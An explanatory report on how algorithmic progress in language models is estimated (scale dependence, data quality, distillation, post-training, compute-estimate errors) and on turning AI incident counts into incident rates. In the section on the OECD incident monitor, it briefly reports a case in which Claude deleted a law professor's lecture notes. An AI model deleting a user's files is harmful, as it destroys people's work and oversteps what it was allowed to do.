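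Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats scale dependence as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail unless they also limit compute. One possible reason is that existing algorithms become more valuable as training runs grow, even if all research into new ones stops. Forethought considers scale dependence only weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a bad guide to the future.

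Researchers limited to small training runs might also discard innovations of this kind, some of which could even make a small model worse.

### How far the curves can be trusted

The largest Transformers in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and were trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Extrapolating their curve to the 2023 budgets means extending it to about 65,000 times as much compute. The LSTM curve must be extended even further, because the largest LSTM was smaller and an LSTM would need far more compute than a Transformer to reach the same loss.

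A small error in slope has a large effect over such a distance. In the worked example, the old design has an exponent of 0.075 and the gain at 10²² FLOP is 1,000. If the two designs still differ tenfold at 10¹⁶ FLOP but the old design's exponent is 0.086, the gain at 10²² FLOP falls to about 100. With an exponent of 0.067, it rises to about 10,000.

In an appendix to the current version, Gundlach and colleagues vary the LSTM's exponent in this way. The estimated gain runs from 485-fold to 35,860-fold over one range of exponents, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold over a wider one. The lowest estimate, 17-fold, is only about twice the gain they measured at small scale. The total of 3,360 is therefore best read as showing that scale dependence could explain most of the historical estimate, but it is too imprecise to confirm that estimate.

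The evidence that the slopes differ at all is stronger, since the Transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold within the range of the experiments. Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found that Transformer speech models improved more steeply than LSTM speech models as they grew. But a 2022 study of machine translation varied the amount of data and found little difference between several designs, including one that combined an LSTM with a Transformer.

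Poor settings could also have made the LSTM look worse than it is. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a model during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If larger LSTMs needed other adjustments that nobody has found, their measured curve would be too flat, and extrapolating from it would overstate the Transformer's advantage. The team tuned the learning rate equally carefully for both designs, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

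The Transformer's slope is better supported, although it differs between studies. The team's exponent of 0.094 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found with the same method of splitting text. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained 0.154 with a different method and different data. A steeper curve for the Transformer would raise the extrapolated gain if the LSTM's curve stayed the same, but changing the data would probably alter both curves.

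### Innovations outside the experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of innovations, and they tested most of these for scale dependence only as a group. A commenter on Byrnes's post counted more than 40 innovations in the field and listed many that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, had used in their models. They include:

- mixture-of-experts designs with hundreds of small experts, and better ways to balance the work among them;
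- multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory that long texts require;
- multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead;
- Muon, an optimiser that the commenter credits with about a twofold gain on its own;
- YaRN, which extends a model to longer texts with little extra training;
- GRPO, a cheaper form of reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models.

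Most of these came after mid-2023, when the paper's coverage ends, so leaving them out does not undermine its account of the earlier trend, but they do matter when applying its conclusions to current models. Byrnes, who says he is not remotely an expert, responded to such comments by raising his estimate of core design improvements since 2018 from 3–5-fold to about 10-fold, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Even a 10-fold gain over eight years means efficiency grew by only about a third each year.

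Counting FLOP also misses some improvements. FlashAttention, for example, makes training faster on the same chips without reducing the number of operations. Other techniques keep training from failing or make large runs possible. They show little benefit in small-scale ablations, although a frontier training run might be impossible without them.

The most important omission from Gundlach and colleagues' ablations is probably data, which they left out because a loss measured on one body of text is hard to compare with a loss on another. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a broader experiment that covers datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb and openly published model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The recipes include changes to optimisers, positional encodings, normalisation, activation functions and initial parameter values, so the experiment compares whole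 recipes instead of adding up the effects of single components. Patel and Han attribute most of the improvement to the datasets. In the opening, which OODA Loop reprints in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they describe the experiment as relatively small, so it may also miss gains that appear only in much larger models.

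## Data quality, distillation and unrecorded compute

Analysts produce most estimates of algorithmic progress by subtracting the effect of recorded training compute from the total improvement in capability. These estimates therefore include the effects of better data, unrecorded compute and preparation for particular benchmarks, as well as real improvements to algorithms.

Suppose models become twice as efficient in a year. At the start of the year the records include all the compute behind each model, but by the end the actual amount is 1.5 times the recorded one. The analyst will then find

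measured efficiency gain = true efficiency gain × growth in (actual compute / recorded compute)

which is 2 × 1.5, or 3-fold. Only a change in the ratio matters. If the records had missed a third of the compute in both years, the estimate would still be 2-fold.

Studies that divide AI progress between scaling and algorithms treat data quantity and data quality differently. "Algorithmic progress in language models" (Ho et al., 2024), for example, counts larger datasets as scaling and any benefit from cleaner or better-chosen data as algorithmic progress.

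### The argument that most of it is data

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (August 2025) proposes dividing AI progress among compute, algorithms and data, rather than attributing everything except compute to algorithms. Millidge thinks better data has mattered far more than most changes in model design. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs much better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test.

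He also points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from large AI developers as far as he could tell. The developers pay doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and commission copies of popular websites where models can practise tasks.

The Qwen3 comparison does not isolate data quality, because training on a larger dataset also takes more compute. The spending shows that developers expect a return from better data, but not how large the return is. Millidge argues mainly from experience and says he could be wrong. He suggests testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same compute.

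One reader of the essay replied that data progress "still counts". Another described how it might continue, with a company repeatedly identifying a valuable skill that its models lack and collecting data to teach it. On this view, Millidge could be right about the cause of past progress even if progress is not about to slow.

The person who shared the essay on a forum cited the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues as support but later withdrew that interpretation. Those experiments measure loss on a fixed body of text. Better data might greatly improve a model's answers to science questions while barely improving its predictions of ordinary web pages. Better data therefore probably accounts for a small part of the remainder in research on loss, such as Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, and a larger part in research on benchmark scores.

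Byrnes separates data from four other kinds of improvement: core learning algorithms, methods for handling long texts, engineering for particular hardware, and changes such as training on human feedback that he does not think efficiency can measure. He is almost certain that better data helps the best models but doesn't know by how much. As a rough check, he considers nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could consist of

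6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data)

Data would then account for 45%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 100-fold gain that did not come from hardware. But he chose the factors to fit the total and did not check them in detail, so the example shows only that his account is possible.

*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critical response to Byrnes's post, offers a case without distillation or synthetic data. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two 2023 model families on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, although the 2023 models used about ten times more compute. Byrnes replied that, if anything, this favours data over algorithms, since Gopher was the older model. The comparison cannot show whether data or algorithms explain the result, because DeepMind could have had better data, better methods or both.

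### Comparing datasets

Gundlach and colleagues report dataset results from DataComp-LM, a large comparison that Li and colleagues published in 2024, rather than running their own experiments. Li and colleagues claim a 10-fold gain in compute efficiency for their best dataset. At budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most older web datasets differed in compute efficiency by no more than a factor of three. Switching between typical web datasets would therefore have saved a developer at most two thirds of its compute, while adopting the best new one might have saved 90%.

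Gundlach and colleagues used the threefold figure when they combined the gains for small models. Using tenfold instead would raise their total from 76-fold to about 250-fold, still far below the historical estimate of 22,000-fold. Since the historical estimate is based on loss, better data may have contributed little to it.

Patel and Han ran the kind of test that Millidge had proposed. They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They measured performance by the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, known together as OLMES, rather than by loss. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 was equivalent to using 12.0 times more compute, and the change in recipes to using 3.7 times more.

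These gains overlap more than Patel and Han suggest. When they changed both the data and the recipe, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain if it is credited first with its full 12-fold gain, but 52% if recipes are credited first with their full 3.7-fold gain.

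Patel and Han describe the two drivers as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in OLMES scores across all the combinations. But that result comes from one training run per combination, and it concerns scores, not compute. Whichever of the two is credited first, data contributed at least half of the gain in these small models.

The Pile shows how much a dataset's measured quality depends on the benchmark. It combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, yet models trained on it scored lower on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han point out that OLMES consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so much of the Pile may not have helped. Models trained on the Pile might well have scored higher than the OpenWebText models on a programming test.

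Analysts could include data quality in a regression if they could measure it with a single number. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam and Chen, 2025) adds such a number to the scaling law for loss and estimates its effect by corrupting training text with controlled amounts of noise. Loss rose predictably as quality fell, and models tolerated moderate corruption fairly well. But real datasets also differ in subject, difficulty and closeness to the test, and the Pile's results suggest that no single number could describe all these differences.

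Data quality may matter more or less in larger models. Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps larger models less, because these models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text and need more text than strict filtering leaves. But Gundlach and colleagues cite work in which careful data selection made loss fall more steeply as the dataset grew, which would make good data more valuable at scale. Patel and Han's experiment is too small to settle this. It also leaves out the expert-written and synthetic data that Millidge considers so important, because most of its datasets are subsets of the same web crawl.

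### Distillation and synthetic data

Records of training compute usually include the compute used to train a distilled model (the "student") but not the larger model it learned from (the "teacher"). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training compute. By the usual accounting, this is a more than 30-fold efficiency gain.

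BERT and its student together used 103% of BERT's compute, so distilling one student saved nothing overall. The saving grows as more students share a teacher. With ten such students, the total would be 130% of BERT's compute, or 13% per student. Training ten separate BERTs would take nearly eight times that total.

Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on which kind of progress is being measured. A developer who already has access to the teacher needs only the student's compute, so the 30-fold gain applies to catch-up progress but is misleading for frontier progress. As the Epoch AI essay explains, if nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but doesn't let developers produce better ones with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

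Synthetic data also requires compute to run the teacher model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the teacher, while training on it takes six per parameter of the student. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, generating each token takes 20 operations for every 6 recorded in the student's training. If the developer discards half the generated text, the unrecorded compute rises to 40 operations for every 6. Training several models on the same text would reduce the generation compute per model.

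Byrnes believes distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. A reader objected that distillation should reduce costs only once, when developers first adopt it, and that small and large models should then improve at the same pace. Byrnes answered that a student model of fixed size improves whenever its teacher model does, so ever smaller students can reach a given score. If he is right, costs could keep falling without improvements in distillation, as long as developers keep building better teachers.

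Distillation is unlikely to explain the whole remainder. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6-fold a year already excludes known distilled models, although developers may have distilled some of the others from larger models without disclosing it.

### Compute after pre-training

According to Epoch AI's article on GPT-5, until 2024 most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training (all later training). Records of pre-training compute alone therefore captured nearly all of these models' training compute.

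Reasoning models changed this because they learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* describes a roughly 10-fold increase in compute for reasoning training within a few months, between OpenAI's o1 and o3. If post-training compute grew 10-fold every four months, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. A record of pre-training compute alone would then omit half of the total, which would nearly double the measured efficiency gain over those months.

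Even a complete record of compute would make attribution difficult, because compute can improve performance much more in post-training than the same amount would in pre-training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training. Total training cost would fall about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million. This efficiency gain also depends on having problems and answers that suit this kind of training, so it is hard to divide between algorithms and data.

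Training records also exclude the compute that models use to answer questions. In Epoch AI's benchmark runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 2–3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its "extended thinking" setting multiplied this by another 10–20, for a combined increase of 20–60 times. If the extra tokens raise the score, a regression on training compute and date will attribute the gain to the date.

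Companies' own reports can count some improvements twice. Byrnes imagines that Anthropic buys more chips, and that communication delays between them reduce their average speed from 60% to 40% of the maximum. Its engineers then bring the speed back to 60%. The company could reasonably call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but an analyst who assumes that the new chips run at 60% has already counted that gain as growth in compute. Byrnes suspects that such double counting contributed to a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress was about 4-fold a year.

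### Errors in compute estimates

Random errors in recorded compute also move credit from compute to time. In the running example with 30 models, the true coefficients are 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for date, and the correlation between the two drivers is 0.95. Suppose the recorded value of standardised log compute is the true value plus random noise with variance τ². Apart from chance, the regression then gives

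compute coefficient = b_C × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + τ²)

time coefficient = b_T + ρ × b_C × τ² / (1 − ρ² + τ²)

With τ² = 0.05, the compute coefficient is 0.6 × 0.0975 / 0.1475, or about 0.40. The time coefficient is 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.1475, or about 0.59, so the estimates reverse the true ranking of the drivers.

If compute and date were uncorrelated, noise of this size would lower the compute coefficient only to 0.57. At a correlation of 0.95, however, the variation in compute that is independent of date has a variance of just 0.0975. The noise increases that variance by half, so a third of the apparent variation in compute at a given date is error.

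The table expresses the noise as a typical error in compute, using the same assumption as before that one standard deviation is a factor of five for compute and a year for date. The last column gives the efficiency gain an analyst would infer.

| Typical error in compute | Noise variance | Compute coefficient | Time coefficient | Inferred gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.9-fold |
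| Factor of 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 11-fold |
| Factor of 2 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.77 | about 400-fold |

Neither the regression's fit nor its standard errors show that the coefficients are wrong. With τ² = 0.05, the regression still explains 96.4% of the variance in the score, compared with 97.6% without noise. Adding AI models to the dataset shrinks the standard errors but does not correct the coefficients.

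An error of a factor of two would be modest for a closed model's compute estimate. Published estimates for GPT-4.5 differ about 60-fold, and even Epoch AI's range based on OpenAI's chips spans a factor of nearly five. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for Google's Gemini models to use in its 2025 study of reasoning models. Uncertainty about compute matters less in a broad sample of open models, such as most of the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues studied, because developers often publish the size and token count of open models, and compute varies more than a thousandfold across that sample.

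An analyst who knew the variance of the noise could correct for it, but the correction is sensitive to the variance assumed. If the true variance is 0.05, assuming 0.02 gives a corrected compute coefficient of 0.46, and assuming 0.08 gives 0.87.

The formulas also hold only if the errors are unrelated to the scores. Alan Thompson's estimates rely partly on benchmark results, so they probably break this condition and push the compute coefficient up instead of down.

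### What reasoning models did to the split

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did much better than GPT-4o on mathematics and science tests, although it probably used less than 20% more training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimates that o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The estimate is based on a curve relating score to pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models.

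If o1 did use 20% more training compute, that increase accounts for only about 8% of a ninefold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 92% includes the effects of reinforcement learning, the data for it and the extra compute used to answer questions.

The Epoch AI analysts estimated a gain of roughly 10-fold across the benchmarks and model pairs they examined, with results ranging from 1-fold to 100-fold. They used the Claude models to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer answers. Each contributed a gain of roughly threefold, and the two multiply to about 10-fold. This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

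The overall estimate may be too low, because newer GPT models also had better algorithms than older ones. If part of their improvement came from those algorithms, the fitted curve exaggerates the effect of compute and understates how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. But the estimate may be too high for tasks outside mathematics and science. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement.

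The spread of reasoning models coincided with faster progress overall. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score on its capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon also began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight kinds of trend on four measures by fitting each trend to earlier models and checking how well it predicted later ones.

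| Measure | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | No sign |

Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall on the three measures that accelerated. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves without a sudden break also predicted well, so the analysts could not determine the exact growth rate.

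They could not isolate the cause either. Within a few months, developers began to train with more reinforcement learning, use more compute to generate answers, and build models that write out their reasoning. The acceleration is good evidence that something other than pre-training compute became more important in 2024, but a regression with a single indicator for reasoning models could not separate the effects of the three changes.

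GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which makes it the clearest case of capability rising while recorded compute fell. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times more training compute than the one before. According to Transformer, continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP to pre-train GPT-5.

Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choice of a smaller training run to high returns on post-training and pressure from competitors. Applying the new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more time, experiments and training data than OpenAI had.

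Compute looks more important if experiments are counted along with final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, which covers both, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its development as a whole probably used more. An analyst who counts only final runs will therefore attribute GPT-5's improvement to better methods and miss the contribution of the compute OpenAI used to find them.

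### Optimisation for benchmarks

Developers may also prepare their models more closely for benchmarks each year. This raises scores without changing recorded compute, so it too is counted in measured algorithmic progress. A reader of Scher's post on catch-up progress gave this preparation as one reason his estimates might be too high. Test questions could also leak into the training data of later models.

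Millidge compares the effect of targeted data to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 may still be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark measures this. Some of the gain from targeted training presumably reflects useful skills rather than test preparation.

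Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setup, so the result is what one would expect if developers had mainly improved the skills they trained for. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easiest. WeirdML is a limited check, however, because its index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too short to reveal a change in trend.

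## From incident counts to incident rates

A rise in reported AI incidents also has several possible causes. People may be using AI more, the same amount of use may be causing more harm, or a larger part of the harm may be reaching the databases. For any period,

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × probability of being reported

The middle factor is the incident rate, which is what most people want to know when they ask whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

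growth in reports = growth in exposure + growth in the rate + growth in reporting

This is one equation with three unknowns, so any three numbers with the right sum fit the count perfectly. The problem is worse than collinearity, which only makes a split between drivers imprecise. Another year of counts doesn't help, because it adds three more unknowns.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the most widely quoted figures: 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase by a factor of 1.55. They come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The first two columns of the table are illustrative assumptions, and the third is calculated from them.

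| Assumed growth in use | Assumed growth in reporting | Implied change in the incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | +55% |
| 20% | None | +30% |
| 20% | 30% | About zero |
| 100% | None | −22% |

The incident rate is also an average over uses that carry different risks. Suppose 90% of use causes one incident per million hours and the other 10% causes five, for an average of 1.4. If the riskier use grows to 30% of the total, the average rises by 57%, to 2.2, although neither kind of use has become more dangerous.

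### How an incident reaches a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages between a harmful event and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident.

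An event must pass every stage to be counted, so small changes in the pass rates multiply. If 60% of events got through each stage, about 4.7% would reach the database. If 65% got through each stage, about 7.5% would, and the count would grow 1.6-fold with no change in use or harm.

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit reports, mostly news articles, and on editors to decide what qualifies. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, an average of 40 each. A few active people could therefore affect the yearly count by starting or stopping their submissions. Stanford HAI considers the records reliable but warns that they favour English-language media and high-profile cases.

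Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, said in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. He also said that journalists cover only some incidents and volunteers submit only some of those. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) likewise says that deepfake scams are prominent in its intake because they are prominent in the news.

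The counts for past years also keep changing as volunteers submit older cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). A fair comparison between two years would use counts taken the same number of months after each year ended.

Surveys don't depend on journalists to report incidents. In a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Among the affected organisations, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This is some evidence that the number of incidents really grew, but companies may also have become better at noticing them, and the survey does not adjust for their increased use of AI.

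### What counts as one incident

The OECD runs a much larger automated database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Stanford HAI reports that the monthly number of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

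The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. For heavily covered incidents, the last factor in the identity is therefore an average number of entries per incident, which can be well above 1.

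Conversely, one entry can stand for a great many people. A recent entry in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers a law professor whose lecture notes Anthropic's Claude deleted, though he later recovered them. Another covers a survey which found that 19.1% of American workers replaced by AI were later asked to return. Each adds one to the monitor's count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the underlying question, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, as unsettled.

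### Dividing by AI news

The OECD adjusts for growing interest in AI by dividing incidents by all AI-related events in the news. In a presentation at the AAAI conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of AI-related events was stable. On its monitor's website, which has entries up to November 2026, the OECD now says that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. The two statements may cover different periods.

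Neither figure is an incident rate in the sense used here. What the OECD calculates is

share of AI news = (exposure × incident rate × reporting) / all AI events in the news

The denominator, the number of AI events in the news, grows with product launches, company results and political disputes, whether or not people use AI more. Suppose use doubles and the number of AI events in the news triples, while the incident rate and the probability of reporting stay the same. Incidents then fall by a third as a share of AI news, although AI is no safer and causes twice as much harm.

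Dividing incident counts by the volume of AI news partly corrects for media attention. If journalists cover incidents and other AI stories more thoroughly by the same proportion, the increase cancels out. The share is therefore useful for checking whether a rise in incidents is just part of a general rise in AI coverage, but it doesn't correct for growth in exposure, which still adds to the incident count.

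Shares can also mislead when analysts compare types of incident. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that the share of coverage is rising for some, falling for others and intermittent for the rest. If a theme goes from 20 of 100 reports to 30 of 200, its share falls from 20% to 15% even though its number of reports grows by half.

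### When the classifier changes

In November 2024 the OECD replaced the older machine-learning methods in its monitor with two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Such a change can create a trend by itself, because real incidents are rare among AI-related news events and even a low rate of false alarms adds many entries.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 daily events are real incidents. An old classifier finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.2% of the other 990 events, so it records about 8 + 2 = 10 incidents a day. A new classifier finds 90% and wrongly flags 1%, so it records about 9 + 10 = 19. The count nearly doubles on the day of the switch, although the number of real incidents has not. An analyst who fitted a straight line through the monthly counts would see a steady rise.

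The remedy is to apply the new classifier to the old events, which the OECD said it was doing. If that is too expensive, running both classifiers on the same few months gives a conversion factor. The monitor may need such a correction again, because the explanations on its website now refer to categories, such as "Beneficial Use", that are not in the published methodology.

A third project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk, cause and severity. Because the model only classifies incidents already in the database, replacing it can change the trend within each category but not the total. Booth used the tracker to show that reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

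The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested eight models on ten incidents. When each model classified the same incident three times, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same answer 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69%. Human experts don't provide a firm standard either, since two reviewers' severity ratings had an agreement score of only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

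After improving the instructions, the team found that Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two humans on all five classification schemes. But the team had developed those instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result may be too favourable. The team plans to reclassify the whole database with its updated choice of model, which should prevent an artificial jump between old and new entries. The reclassification may still change published trends by category.

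### Choosing a measure of exposure

To turn a reliable incident count into a rate, an analyst also needs a measure of use. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of such a measure the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. He says the problem hardly arises in only one area, self-driving vehicles, because American regulators require crash reports and companies know how many miles their vehicles drive. In other areas, people disagree about what to count. For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of files produced, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which they could do harm.

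Adoption rates do not measure exposure. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

For general-purpose systems such as chatbots, there are four obvious candidates for the denominator of an incident rate. One is agent-hours, the time that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, spend working.

| Measure | Main fault |
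|---|---|
| Users | Someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who talks to a chatbot for hours |
| Queries | A request for a recipe counts as much as a request for medical advice |
| Tokens | The total rises when models reason at greater length about the same tasks |
| Agent-hours | An agent that can only read files counts as much as one that can delete them or spend money |

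Measuring incidents per token can introduce a very large error. In the tests described earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking produced 20–60 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If every user switched from the older model to the newer one and the number of incidents stayed the same, the incident rate per token would fall by 95–98%.

User numbers are the easiest of the four to find. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady between these dates, ChatGPT averaged about 220 million weekly users in 2024 and 575 million in 2025, a 2.6-fold increase. Dividing the AI Incident Database's counts by these averages gives a 40% fall in incidents per ChatGPT user.

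That result means little because the database also covers self-driving cars, facial recognition and deepfake scams, which can harm people who don't use AI. It would be better to compare each system's incidents with how much that system is used, but Booth reports that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023.

Even in a hospital, where staff already record adverse events, Santoro finds three plausible denominators: every output of an AI model, every recommendation a clinician responds to, and every patient encounter in which AI is active. Suppose 1,000 stays lead to 10 adverse events, and each stay involves 10 recommendations and 200 outputs. The rate is then 10 per 1,000 stays, 1 per 1,000 recommendations, or 0.05 per 1,000 outputs. If a software update doubles the number of outputs, the rate per output halves even though patients are no safer.

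Santoro adds that none of these rates would show whether AI caused the adverse events, because that requires a comparison with care given without AI. He also wants separate rates by race, gender and insurance status, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate in one group is high. But a count of victims is still a minimum estimate of how many people need help, even if it doesn't show whether the technology is getting safer, so his claim that a count is uninterpretable without a denominator goes too far.

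### Poisson regression with an offset

With a measure of exposure, an analyst can estimate the trend in the rate and allow for chance. If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the count in any period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Poisson regression uses this to fit an equation such as

log(expected count) = log(exposure) + a + b × year

The term log(exposure) is called an offset. The analyst fixes its coefficient at 1, so doubling exposure doubles the expected count if nothing else changes. Subtracting the offset from both sides gives

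log(expected count / exposure) = a + b × year

The yearly change in the rate is therefore a factor of e^b. Other predictors can take the place of the year or join it.

The AI Incident Database's count rose from 233 to 362, a factor of 1.55, so e^b is 1.55 divided by the growth in exposure. If use doubled, e^b is 0.78. The standard error of b is √(1/233 + 1/362), or 0.084, so the 95% interval for e^b under that assumption is 0.66 to 0.92.

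This interval is too narrow because it accounts only for chance variation in the counts and is calculated as if use had exactly doubled. If use had grown 1.5-fold instead, the estimate would be 1.04, well outside the interval. The offset also doesn't adjust for reporting, so e^b is the change in the incident rate multiplied by the change in the probability that an incident is reported.

Incident counts also tend to vary more than a Poisson distribution allows (overdispersion) because incidents arrive in clusters. A faulty update can harm many people in the same week, a dramatic case can send journalists looking for similar ones, and volunteers may submit reports in batches. As a result, 30 clustered incidents contain less information than 30 independent ones.

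To check for this, the analyst divides each squared residual by the expected count and averages the results, with a small correction for the number of coefficients. The average should be about 1 for Poisson data. If the variance of the monthly counts is instead four times their mean, the standard error doubles and the interval for e^b widens to 0.56–1.08. The data would then be compatible with no fall in the rate, even if use really doubled.

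A common alternative is negative binomial regression, which lets the underlying rate vary at random from month to month. Its variance is

variance = mean + α × mean²

where α measures the extra variation. With a mean of 30 incidents a month and α = 0.1, the variance is 30 + 90 = 120, again four times the mean.

Use has grown along with the calendar year, so log exposure and year are collinear. An estimate of the coefficient of log exposure would therefore be as unreliable as the split between compute and release date. Fixing the coefficient at 1 assumes that new users are as careful as earlier ones, which may not be true.

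### Classifying trends in harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a simpler method for the many harms with too little data for a regression. The analyst first defines who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm H and exposure E in two periods, using direct measurements if possible, combinations of partial sources if not, and expert judgement as a last resort. If even the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

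The change in the harm rate is then

ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

Its sign and the direction of exposure place the harm in one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
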